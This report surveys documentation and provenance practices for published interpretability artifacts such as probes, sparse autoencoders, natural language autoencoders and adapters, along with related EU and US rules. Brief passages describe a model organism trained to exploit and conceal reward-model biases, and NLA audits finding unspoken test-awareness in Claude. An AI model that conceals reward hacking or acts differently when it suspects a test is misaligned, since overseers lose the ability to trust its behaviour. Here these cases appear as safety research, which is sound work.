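# Documentation and provenance standards for third-party safety and interpretability artifacts

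## What is shared and what its user has to trust

Researchers who study large language models publish tools as well as papers. Some tools detect a property, such as deception, in a model's internal computation. Others describe the computation in words or change the model's behaviour. Each tool works only with one particular language model, and its output is meaningless unless the user connects the two correctly. Such a tool, published as a file or set of files, is called an *artifact*. The user did not make the artifact, which is often fitted to a model from yet another developer, and so depends on the accompanying documents to connect it to the model and to judge how far to trust it.

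The supply of interpretability tools has grown quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) announced a suite of tools for looking inside the open Gemma 3 models. The company reported training more than a trillion parameters for the suite and said it knew of no larger open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Alibaba Cloud offers a similar suite, Qwen-Scope, for its own models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a way to turn a model's internal numbers into text, and was accompanied by trained examples for open models. *NLA Models* (kitft) lists eight of these in four pairs, for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, and the most popular has about 2,450 downloads. Publishing such a tool doesn't require a lab's resources. *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* (kameshkanna)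 reports training a replica of one, under the same name as the original, on a single graphics processor for about $25.

### Activations, layers and base models

A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation. For the three-token sentence "I like cats", it computes 84 activations, or about 300,000 numbers, before it starts to reply. Those numbers presumably contain the information that the sentence concerns cats, but a person cannot see this by looking at them.

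A location such as "layer 20" is ambiguous. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for Google's suite, counts layers from zero, so its layer 20 is the twenty-first. It also takes activations from three places within each layer, and the activation values differ between them.

An artifact's *base model* is the exact model version it was made for. Versions are easy to confuse. Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, each with a pretrained version and an instruction-tuned version, which Google trained further to work as a chatbot. The two versions of each size have the same dimensions but different weights, so the same sentence produces lists of the same length but with different numbers. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the suite contains separate tools for all ten models.

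### Four kinds of artifact

A *probe* is a small classifier for one property. To make one, a researcher collects activations from texts with and without the property and fits weights that separate the two groups. In the common linear form, the entire artifact is a list of weights *w*, one for each number in the activation, and an offset *b*. The user takes an activation *h* and computes the score *w·h + b*, which a threshold can turn into yes or no. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe is 3,585 numbers, a file of about 14 kilobytes. Probes take very little compute to run, as Anthropic acknowledges in its introduction to a competing method, but each detects only the property its researcher trained it on. The user cannot tell from the numbers alone what that property was, or at which layer the researcher collected the activations.

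A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large learned dictionary and then rebuilds the activation from them. Written compactly, the version that McDougall and colleagues use is

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *a*),  *x̂* = *Df* + *c*

where *x* is the activation, *E*, *D*, *a* and *c* are learned weights, σ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, and *x̂* is the rebuilt activation. The list *f* has one entry per feature, from about 16,000 to about a million in Google's suite, and almost all the entries are zero. At the "medium" setting some 30 to 60 are not. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* likens a feature to a detector for one concept, so that "I like cats" sets off the feature for words about cats. The publisher supplies the learned weights and a short configuration file, usually many times over: in Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the folder for a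 single Gemma model, there are SAEs for different layers, places, dictionary sizes and degrees of sparsity. What comes out is a list of feature numbers with strengths. The names of the features are a later interpretation, which a person or another model arrives at by looking at the texts that activate each feature most.

A *text explainer* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. One type, the *activation oracle*, answers questions about them. In Anthropic's procedure, researchers run the model under study, copy some of its activations, and add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder tokens. The prompt contains the layer the activations came from, followed by a question in plain English. In one test, the model under study gave hints about a secret word that it had learned never to state, and the researchers asked the oracle what the word was.

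The May 2026 release contains the other type, *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs). An NLA is a pair of models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, which gives some measure of how much the text captured. Both are language models, so the files are large. kitft's verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, has about 8 billion parameters, and its reconstructor has about 5 billion. According to the card, neither is useful as a general-purpose language model.

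An *adapter* is a small set of weight changes to a base model. In the usual form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the publisher keeps a weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*. The adapted model then computes with *W + sBA*, where *s* is a scaling constant. For a square matrix with 3,584 rows and a rank of 8, the publisher has to share 57,344 numbers instead of 12.8 million. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the specification for the most common adapter files, lists a weights file, a configuration file and a README. In an example from Hugging Face, which also runs the main site for sharing such files, its software saves 6.3 megabytes of adapter weights for a model of 350 million parameters. The adapted model still takes in and produces text, but it behaves differently from the base model.

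An artifact can be of more than one kind. For example, anicka's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-universal-av* is a text explainer distributed as an adapter. Its user needs Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both as the model whose activations they want explained and as the model that the adapter turns into an explainer. They could use the wrong model in either role.

Researchers often use adapters to distribute *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that others can test whether their methods find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worked with one based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its makers had trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers, then taught it to exploit 47 of them and conceal this. Labeling a model organism is itself a safety matter, because someone who loads the adapter without the label gets a working chatbot with a hidden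 flaw.

### Why a wrong connection is hard to notice

Someone who downloads an ordinary language model can type a question and look at the answer. An artifact is much harder to judge, partly because it is only part of a working system. An adapter's files, for example, do not contain the base model. Hugging Face's loading software finds the base model by reading a name that the publisher wrote in the configuration file. The format recommends including that name but does not require it, and in the published examples the entry for the base model's exact revision is empty.

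The software also does little to catch mistakes. It stops when two lists differ in length, but a probe made for layer 12 returns an ordinary score at layer 20. In *Exploring generalization in NLA's*, kameshkanna tested an explainer on the wrong layers by running a verbalizer made for layer 20 on activations from all 28 layers of the Qwen model, using 2,000 texts. A reconstructor then tried to rebuild each activation from its description. At layers 0, 1 and 27, the descriptions were no more specific to their text than descriptions of unrelated texts. The reconstruction picked out the right activation among the top ten of 500 in 68% of cases at layer 20, but in only 0.5% at layer 27, which is worse than guessing. This is one developer's work on one model. Still, the verbalizer produced a description every time, and the descriptions were reasonably good between layers 10 and 25, so a user with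 the wrong layer would have trouble telling whether a description was slightly off or just noise.

Scaling causes similar trouble. In the card for *nla-phi4-universal-av-v2*, an explainer of Microsoft's Phi-4, anicka tells users to set the overall length of the activation vector to 150. Multiplying the vector by 150 instead makes it about 130 times too large and produces garbage, though users are likely to notice an error that obvious. The same publisher heads the connection instructions for the Qwen explainer "the part everyone gets wrong". Google folded the scaling into the weights of its SAEs, so users should not apply any. Using one artifact's scaling method on another can therefore give bad results.

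Adapters can also fail without a clear sign that something is wrong. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) applied an adapter to the wrong base model, which produced "visible-but-meaningless behavioral change". Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* describes another case, in which the publisher forgets to save the final classification layer and every user gets a new random one. The software prints a warning, but it prints the same warning when a user correctly loads a complete adapter.

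All this matters more because safety teams don't just explore with these tools but act on what they report. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes using NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the explanations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, though it never said so. Such a finding affects how much weight to give the model's good behaviour in the test. Anthropic also reports that the explanations are sometimes false and can even quote phrases that were not in the text, and its researchers look for independent confirmation before they fully trust a finding. Those researchers had the advantage of having built both the model and the explainer. An outside user who finds an invented phrase needs the publisher's record to tell whether it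 came from the method's ordinary unreliability or from a faulty connection.

### Documentation and provenance

*Documentation* is what the publisher says about an artifact. *Provenance* is the checkable record of what the artifact was made from, by whom and with which files. Google's card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* shows why the two need separate names. In it, Google says it trained the folder's SAEs on the instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, but an example a few lines later describes some of the same SAEs as trained on gemma-v3-270m-pt, a pretrained model less than a tenth of the size.

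The example is very probably left over from another card. A user can check part of this without asking Google, because the two models have activations of different lengths, so the dimensions of an SAE's weights rule one of them out. But the user can't tell from the dimensions whether the SAE belongs to the pretrained or the instruction-tuned version of the larger model, because they are the same for both. To find out, the user has to test the SAE on both versions or trust Google.

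A *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, can show that the user has the same file the publisher tested, but not whether the test was any good. An artifact with a flawless provenance record can still work badly, and an honestly written card can contain very little that an outsider can verify.

### Who knows what

The publisher chose the base model, the layer and the scaling, and has seen at least some of the failures. Nobody else will know most of this unless the publisher writes it down.

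The hosting site records details of the upload. For huypn16's *sae-qwen-2.5-14B-OMS-16x*, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a Qwen model, Hugging Face displays the account name, an identifier for the upload, the file sizes and the results of a scan for unsafe code. The publisher cannot easily misstate these facts, but none of them concerns training. The site is less reliable on how an artifact relates to its base model. It lists Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) as a "finetuned" version of its Qwen base model, although an SAE is a separate network that leaves the model unchanged.

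The *user* knows which copy of the base model is running and what the tool is for, and sees the output, but usually hasn't seen the tool work correctly before. The *auditor* is whoever must decide whether the user's conclusion holds, such as a colleague, a reviewer or possibly a regulator. Auditors start with the least information. If a user reports that an explainer found signs of deception at layer 20, the auditor needs the publisher's record to learn whether that was the right layer to examine, and the user's own record to confirm that the user examined it.

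## What existing documentation rules ask for

People who publish an artifact usually document it in a format meant for complete models or datasets. These formats cover much of what an auditor needs, such as test results, known limits and the licence. They include very little about how to connect an artifact to its base model, because complete models don't need this step.

### The formats and their purposes

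*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the *model card*, a one- or two-page document that developers publish with a trained model. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Much of the card covers results for separate groups of people, in response to products such as face recognition systems, whose failures for some groups were discovered only after the products were in use. The paper's two worked examples, a detector of smiles in photographs and a classifier of toxic comments, each score a single property, so they are closer to a probe than to a chatbot.

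In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) adapted the *datasheet* from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their version lists more than fifty questions about a dataset, from why its creators made it to who will maintain it. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also wanted creators to write the answers by hand rather than automate them, hoping this would make creators reconsider what they were doing.

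Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a machine-readable dataset format. It builds on a vocabulary that websites already use to describe datasets and, according to *Croissant* (2024), specifies which properties are required, recommended or optional. The Open Data Institute (ODI) counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face alone.

On Hugging Face, a model card is a README file with free text below a block of metadata. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* covers the text, its *Model Cards* explains the metadata, and its *Model(s) Release Checklist* lists steps to take before and after publication. All of this is advice, and Hugging Face tells developers in its course that they can publish a model without a card.

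NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a checklist that authors complete when they submit a paper. One item covers assets they took from others, including models, and another covers new assets they are releasing. Authors may answer "no" but must give a reason.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) introduced the newest format, which describes test results instead of models. The researchers designed it after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Software gathers what is already public about a benchmark, a test run and a model, and combines it in a single record. Publishers don't have to fill in a new form, because the researchers thought such forms had mostly failed to catch on. Its website covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

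### Naming the artifact and its base model

Mitchell and colleagues' "model details" section covers the developer, date, version, type of model, licence and a contact for questions. They included the version so that users could match known bugs to the right release. In their model card for a toxicity classifier, version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did better, so a user who doesn't know which version they have can't tell which results apply.

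The section has no question about the base model. In the smile detector's card, the researchers wrote that they started from a network trained for face recognition but didn't name it. The omission probably did users little harm, since a finished detector can run without that network. An SAE, however, needs its base model to do anything useful.

Hugging Face has a metadata field for the base model, called `base_model`. The template labels it "Finetuned From Model" and marks it as optional. The publisher enters the base model's identifier on the site, which consists of an account name and a model name, and the site links the two pages. The publisher can't specify a revision of the base model in this field, but Hugging Face's structured format for test results has an optional entry for the exact revision of the test dataset, according to its instructions for adding scores.

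The site also records how the two models are related, using one of four labels: adapter, finetune, merge or quantized. (A *quantized* model stores its weights at lower precision to save memory.) The adapter label suits a LoRA file well, but none of the four suits a probe or an SAE, since neither changes the model. The software infers the relation if the publisher doesn't set it, which may be why Kroonen AI's SAE is labeled "finetuned".

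The most useful question about base models comes from the datasheet, which documents datasets rather than models. Gebru and colleagues ask whether a dataset is self-contained or relies on external resources. If it relies on them, the creator should explain whether those resources will continue to exist and stay the same, whether an archived copy is available, and what licences or fees apply. Applied to an SAE, these questions cover most of what a user needs to know about its dependence on a base model. For example, a publisher would have to consider what happens to an SAE trained on Qwen if Alibaba removes or changes the Qwen files.

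A datasheet is only the creator's account. Gebru and colleagues wrote that they did not intend it to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains. MLCommons has since added some of these functions to Croissant. Each file entry in a Croissant description has a field for a hash, and version 1.1, released in January 2026, adds provenance that software can process, using PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for recording what was made from what. MLCommons (2026) describes the aim as a complete lineage for the data.

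A similar record for an SAE would name the person who trained the weights, the model and revision the activations came from, and the texts used. Croissant can describe the texts, but it has no entry for the SAE or the model.

The NeurIPS checklist is the only one of these formats that explicitly calls for the version of somebody else's model. In the guidance on existing assets, the organisers tell authors to state the version they used and its licence. For a paper about an SAE, that includes the base model. But the answer goes in the paper, which someone who downloads the SAE later may never open. The item on new assets helps somewhat because it calls for documentation alongside the files, including details of training, licence and limitations.

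### Connecting the two

The user also needs the *attachment settings*, such as the layer, token position, scaling and prompt format. None of the formats has a field for the layer or the scaling. A publisher who filled in every part of the Hugging Face template could still leave out the vector length that anicka's explainers depend on.

The entry closest to covering the scaling is preprocessing. Mitchell and colleagues include it under evaluation data, with examples such as splitting sentences into tokens and cropping images. Hugging Face has a similar entry under training. A careful publisher could record the scaling there, but a user would have to know to look under training.

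Mitchell and colleagues' section on factors comes closer. One group of factors is *instrumentation*, the equipment that captured the input. A face detector may perform differently with another lens or shutter speed, so the card should describe the equipment. For a probe, the instrument is the base model plus the layer and token position from which the user takes activations. On this reading, the original model card has room for attachment settings, and even for results at the wrong settings. But it wasn't designed for this purpose, and a publisher would have to make the connection unprompted.

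Example code is probably the best substitute at present, because working code has to contain a layer number and a scaling rule, and it is less ambiguous than a sentence about them. The Hugging Face template ends with a code snippet for getting started. Hugging Face's release checklist recommends snippets that users can copy and run with few changes, and recommends that publishers run all their snippets in a clean environment after release.

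That test is weak for artifacts because publishers check only that the code runs without errors. kameshkanna's verbalizer ran without errors at all 27 wrong layers. To be a useful check, a snippet must include the expected output for a particular input, so that users can compare their own output with it.

Hugging Face's checklist also recommends a separate repository, with its own page and card, for every variant of a model, but this is hard to apply to SAEs. Google keeps all the SAEs of *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* in one repository, which seems reasonable because separate pages would be unwieldy. The repository's card has only one set of fields, however, so each SAE's settings have to go in a configuration file next to the weights.

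### Test results and thresholds

Model cards are strongest on testing. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to explain which measures they chose and why, what data they used, and how uncertain the results are. For classifiers, they recommend reporting four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that are actually negative, and the false omission rate is the share of unflagged cases that are actually positive. The smile detector had a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, so many of the older men it labeled as smiling were not.

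"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends stating the decision threshold and why it was chosen, ideally with a slider that shows readers the error rates at other thresholds. Its example card for a smile detector gives all results at a threshold of 0.5. A probe's score means little without a threshold. The current Hugging Face template has entries for testing data, factors, metrics and results, but none for a threshold. A button on the site loads this template into a new card, so publishers are likely to work from a version that doesn't prompt them for a threshold.

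The smile detector's card also warns that the detector is not suitable for recognising emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs went by appearance and not by what the subject felt. Publishers of probes could copy this warning almost directly, since a deception probe has the same problem if its training examples come from a model that researchers instructed to lie. The probe's card should state what the labels recorded, or a user may assume that the probe detects deception in general.

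Evaluation Cards add a check on whether a reader can interpret a published score at all. Reuel and colleagues trace each score to a specific test. In their example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" turns out to mean accuracy on the advanced-math part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. "95% at detecting deception" needs the same treatment. The four signals then work as follows:

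- *Reproducibility* flags a result if settings needed to repeat the test are missing. The basic settings are temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of its answer. Tests of AI agents need three more.
- *Completeness* is the share of 28 fields for which public information about a benchmark exists. It measures whether the information is there, and a badly designed test can score well.
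- *Provenance* records whether the model's developer or somebody else reported the result, and attaches known risks of the benchmark. The reporter states the relationship, so this is not independently established.
- *Comparability* flags results that differ by more than 5% between reports or test setups, and lists the known differences in setup.

Reuel and colleagues do not turn these signals into grades or a pass mark. The signals suit some artifacts better than others. A text explainer generates text, so its user needs to know the temperature and maximum length. A linear probe uses neither, so both fields could be left empty without losing information. But a missing layer number would make the test impossible to repeat, and no signal would flag it.

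The comparability signal also needs care with the small test sets common in this field. The researchers acknowledge that the 5% threshold ignores sampling error. If a probe is right 80% of the time and two teams each test it on 100 fresh examples, their results will differ by more than five percentage points about a third of the time by chance alone.

No format includes a general request for results on other versions of the base model. The Hugging Face checklist comes closest. It recommends that people who upload a quantized model document how its performance differs from the original's. Users can then see how well the quantized model answers questions, for example, but not whether a probe made for the original still works on it. The person who quantized the model may not know that the probe exists.

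Other documentation frameworks don't obviously fill this gap. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares the original model card with two sets of fact sheets, one from IBM and one about explainability. Of the three, only IBM's covers how the developer will keep a system accurate over time. But IBM designed its fact sheets for whole AI systems, which their developers can monitor in use, whereas the publisher of a probe generally can't monitor the probe once others are using it.

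### Limits, licences and upkeep

All the formats have a place for limitations, though the better ones are more specific. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to list out-of-scope uses, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". Hugging Face's template defines a limitation as a likely failure mode and has a separate entry for uses the model will not work for. "Layers below 10 give unreliable descriptions" would fit either entry.

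"Datasheets for Datasets" (Gebru et al.) covers what happens after release in the most detail. It asks whether there is an erratum, who will correct errors, how users will hear about updates, and whether older versions will remain available. Hugging Face has a `new_version` field, which a publisher adds to an old model's page to display a link to its replacement. This works when the publisher of an SAE replaces the SAE. If the developer of the base model releases a new version, the link appears on the base model's page, and a user who looks only at the SAE's page may not learn of it.

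Lic­ences are covered more widely than almost anything else, with a field in the model card, the datasheet, the Hugging Face metadata and Croissant. Croissant 1.1 also lets publishers write terms of use that software can enforce. An artifact may be subject to both its own licence and the base model's, but the Hugging Face metadata has only one licence entry. Gebru and colleagues' datasheet has a separate question about restrictions that third parties have imposed, which would cover the base model's licence.

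A completed model card can still be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writers, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing.

The table compares the formats on the points that matter most for an artifact. "No" means the format has no specific entry for that point, although a publisher could add the information as free text.

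| Information | Model Cards | Datasheets | Hugging Face | Croissant | NeurIPS checklist | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | As an external resource | Name only, optional | No | Yes, with version | Name of the model tested |
| Layer and token position | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Scaling | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Decision threshold | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
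| Test data and metrics | Yes | Recommended data splits | Yes | Data splits | Yes, in the paper | Yes |
| Results on other versions of the base model | No | No | Quantized models only | No | No | No |
| Known limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | In an extension | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Access to test data |
| Corrections and replacements | Version only | Yes | Link to new version | Version only | No | Status, if disclosed |

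### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's main documentation duties for models fall on providers of *general-purpose* models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) summarises the definition of a provider as anyone who develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.

These duties have applied since August 2025. As Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, explain, Article 53 requires a provider to:

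- write technical documentation of the model;
- give usage information to developers who build on it;
- adopt a copyright policy;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of free, open-source models have to do only the last two, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and Article 55 sets further duties for providers of systemic-risk models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers who don't comply.

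A probe does one task, and an SAE produces a list of feature strengths, so neither is a general-purpose model and their publishers have no duties under Article 53. Text explainers and adapters are harder to classify because the result is still a language model with billions of parameters. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that some publishers on Hugging Face declare in their cards that the Act doesn't apply to their model because it isn't general-purpose. Such a declaration doesn't settle whether the Act applies, but it is probably right for most artifacts of this kind because of their scale.

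In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission explained when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier cannot know that figure, the cutoff is instead a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification.

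Artifacts normally fall far below this threshold. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the 7-billion-parameter model took about 8 × 10²³ operations, so the one-third threshold is about 2.7 × 10²³. kameshkanna's $25 explainer for this model used one processor. Even if that processor had performed 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day, it would have completed fewer than 10²⁰ operations, about 3,000 times too few.

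The Act also has rules for *high-risk* systems, including some used in hiring or medical devices. Legislators recently postponed these requirements to 2027–2028, according to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues. An artifact could become part of such a system, for example if a company used a probe to monitor a model that screens job applications. Article 25(4) requires the provider of the system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on what information and technical help the supplier will give.

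The same paragraph exempts third parties who make tools or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, as long as these are not general-purpose models. Someone who publishes a probe under such a licence therefore does not need an agreement with the company. The Commission's guidelines do not count a licence as open source if it restricts a model to research or non-commercial use. That passage concerns general-purpose models, but a publisher of components would be unwise to assume that a looser standard applies to them.

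Recital 89 encourages developers of free and open-source components to adopt common documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets. A recital helps with interpreting a law but creates no duty of its own. Model cards and data sheets also have no entry for a layer or a scaling rule, so a publisher could follow the recital in full and still leave the company unable to connect the probe.

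A company that applies an adapter faces more legal risk than the adapter's publisher. Under Article 25(1) of the EU AI Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Applying an adapter might count as a substantial modification, depending on what it changes. The company would then need documentation that the publisher had no obligation to write.

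Marino and colleagues proposed a way for the business to get this information without any contact with its suppliers. Each supplier would fill in a machine-readable card for its dataset or model, and software would combine the cards to assess the finished system. The proposal provides cards only for projects, datasets and models, so the publisher of an SAE would have to treat it as a model.

Article 50, on transparency, has applied since August 2026. Among other things, it requires systems that generate text or images to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply. This rule could cover a public demo of a text explainer, but it does not cover a probe that outputs a number.

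### US state laws

Three states have laws on frontier AI, and none applies to a small publisher of artifacts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its strictest requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also targets large frontier developers. A large lab that publishes SAEs may be subject to all three laws because of its main models. However, the laws cover safety frameworks and incident reports for those models and have no documentation rules for interpretability tools.

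## How often the requested documentation is supplied

Documentation is mostly voluntary, so what a user gets depends on the publisher's habits. Researchers have surveyed these habits many times, mostly on Hugging Face, where anyone can collect model and dataset cards automatically. About two thirds of the models there now have a card of some kind, but far fewer have one that describes the model's limitations. The surveys cover models and datasets of all kinds, so they are only weak evidence of how people document probes and SAEs.

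### Models and datasets without a card

In the newest count, from September 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found README files for 66.4% of 3,030,698 models and 71.1% of 1,028,533 datasets in public Hugging Face repositories. They checked only whether the file existed, so the count includes empty files. They treat the figures as lower bounds because some owners deleted or closed their repositories before the researchers could collect the files.

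The share was much lower in 2022. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that 39.62% of the 55,280 models on the site and 28.48% of the 6,758 datasets had a card on 4 July that year. Three months later, 32,111 of 74,970 models (42.8%) had one, according to *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). By August 2025 the share had reached 67.04%, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), and it has hardly changed since.

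Some of this rise may come from differences in counting. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues treated an empty card as no card, which makes their figures look worse than the later ones. The effect can be large. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 58.2% of 24,065 datasets had a README file in March 2023, but nearly half of the files were empty, and only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with any text. The 2026 figure of 71.1% should therefore be compared with 58.2%, which makes the improvement real but modest. It is unknown how many of the 2026 cards are empty.

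Popular models and datasets are much more likely to have a card. In 2022, models with cards accounted for 90.5% of model downloads, and in 2023, datasets with non-empty cards accounted for 95.0% of dataset downloads. This helps little if someone wants an SAE for a particular layer of a particular model, since there may be only one, with few downloads.

### What the cards contain

Publishers write about training much more often than about evaluation or limitations. Liang and colleagues used software to search the headings and text of all 32,111 model cards for keywords. They found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, a limitations section in 17.4%, an evaluation section in 15.4% and a section on environmental impact in 2.0%. The share with a limitations section was falling at the time.

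Lang Oreamuno and colleagues looked at fewer cards, but by hand. Two of them sorted the sections of 378 randomly chosen cards into the categories Mitchell and colleagues had proposed for model cards. Of these cards, 93.7% had model details, 57.7% had headings for training data, and 52.4% had headings for intended use. Only 6.9% had a metrics section, and only one card had a section for caveats and recommendations.

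All these figures describe a site that hosted less than 3% as many models as it does now. For a more recent picture, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, took 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They ran every one through a program that converts a model's page into an *AI bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of what a model consists of and where it came from. The resulting files contained:

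- a licence for 73.14% of the models;
- training datasets for 39.35%;
- training settings, such as the learning rate, for 25.40%;
- technical limitations for 16.74%;
- an assessment of safety risks for 9.76%.

The figure for limitations is almost the same as in 2022. This may be a coincidence, because Erfan and colleagues included models without cards and excluded the least used models, two choices that affect the figure in opposite directions.

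*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reported much better coverage. The researchers rated 100 Hugging Face cards in 11 categories, marking each category as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered model architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, though often superficially. About 60% named unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability. The researchers chose the cards to span different types and sizes of model rather than at random, and even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

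The model cards of well-regarded models have gaps too. Puhlfürß and colleagues examined ten cards, five that earlier researchers had praised and five for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results, but none explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time.

Dataset cards show a similar pattern. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues examined a random sample of 321 cards from 2022. The description section had at least some text in 68% of them, and the structure section in 67%, but only 17% had text on how the creators made the dataset and 9% on its biases and limitations. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise a later check by Kapitsaki of 11,682 popular dataset cards, in which only 3.47% described the source of the data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations.

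Yang and colleagues found a usage section in 33.2% of the dataset cards they examined, although Hugging Face's dataset template did not include one. This finding is more encouraging for artifacts, since many publishers evidently explain how to use their files without being asked.

Model, dataset and demo application cards very rarely mention the EU AI Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million of them for the Act's names, and two of the researchers labelled the 2,000 matches by hand. They found that 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, referred to the Act a year after the documentation duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Of the 1,012 model cards in this group, 955 stated that the model complied or named someone else as responsible for compliance, usually in a sentence or a short paragraph. Few explained how the developer had complied. These figures count only mentions,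 and a card could contain everything Article 53 requires without naming the Act.

### Why the rates differ

Depending on the survey, the share of cards or models with test results is anywhere from zero to more than 90%.

| Survey | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | 378 random cards, July 2022 | A section matching "Metrics" | 6.9% |
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | Evaluation keywords in a heading or text | 15.4% |
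| Liang and colleagues | The 100 most downloaded models with cards, October 2022 | The same keywords | 47.0% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 varied cards, 2025 | Any mention of evaluation metrics | Over 90% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | A metric entry in the generated file | 0% |

The software almost certainly caused the zero. The same files contained no intended uses for any of the 97,940 models, though Lang Oreamuno and colleagues had found a heading for intended use in half of their sample. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the program extracts information may affect which fields appear.

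Popularity accounts for much of the remaining spread, as the two rows from Liang and colleagues show. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words, against 191 for all cards. Licences are also more common among popular models. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises a study of 159,000 models in which 32% specified a licence, compared with 73% of the models with more than 100 downloads. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85.0% of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had an explicit licence and 99.6% had a card. The 32% figure is probably also the oldest of the three, so time may explain some of the difference.

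Counting headings gives lower figures than looking for the information itself. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues counted metrics separately from evaluation data, so a card could describe its test data at length and still not count as having metrics. Publishers also choose their own headings. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their sample of 100 cards, including 97 for usage information and 52 for evaluation. Software that looks for a fixed list of names will miss some of these.

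Of the cards that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues sampled, 31% had an intended-use heading with no text under it, and only about 21% had any text there. This pattern would result if training software created the headings and left publishers to write the text.

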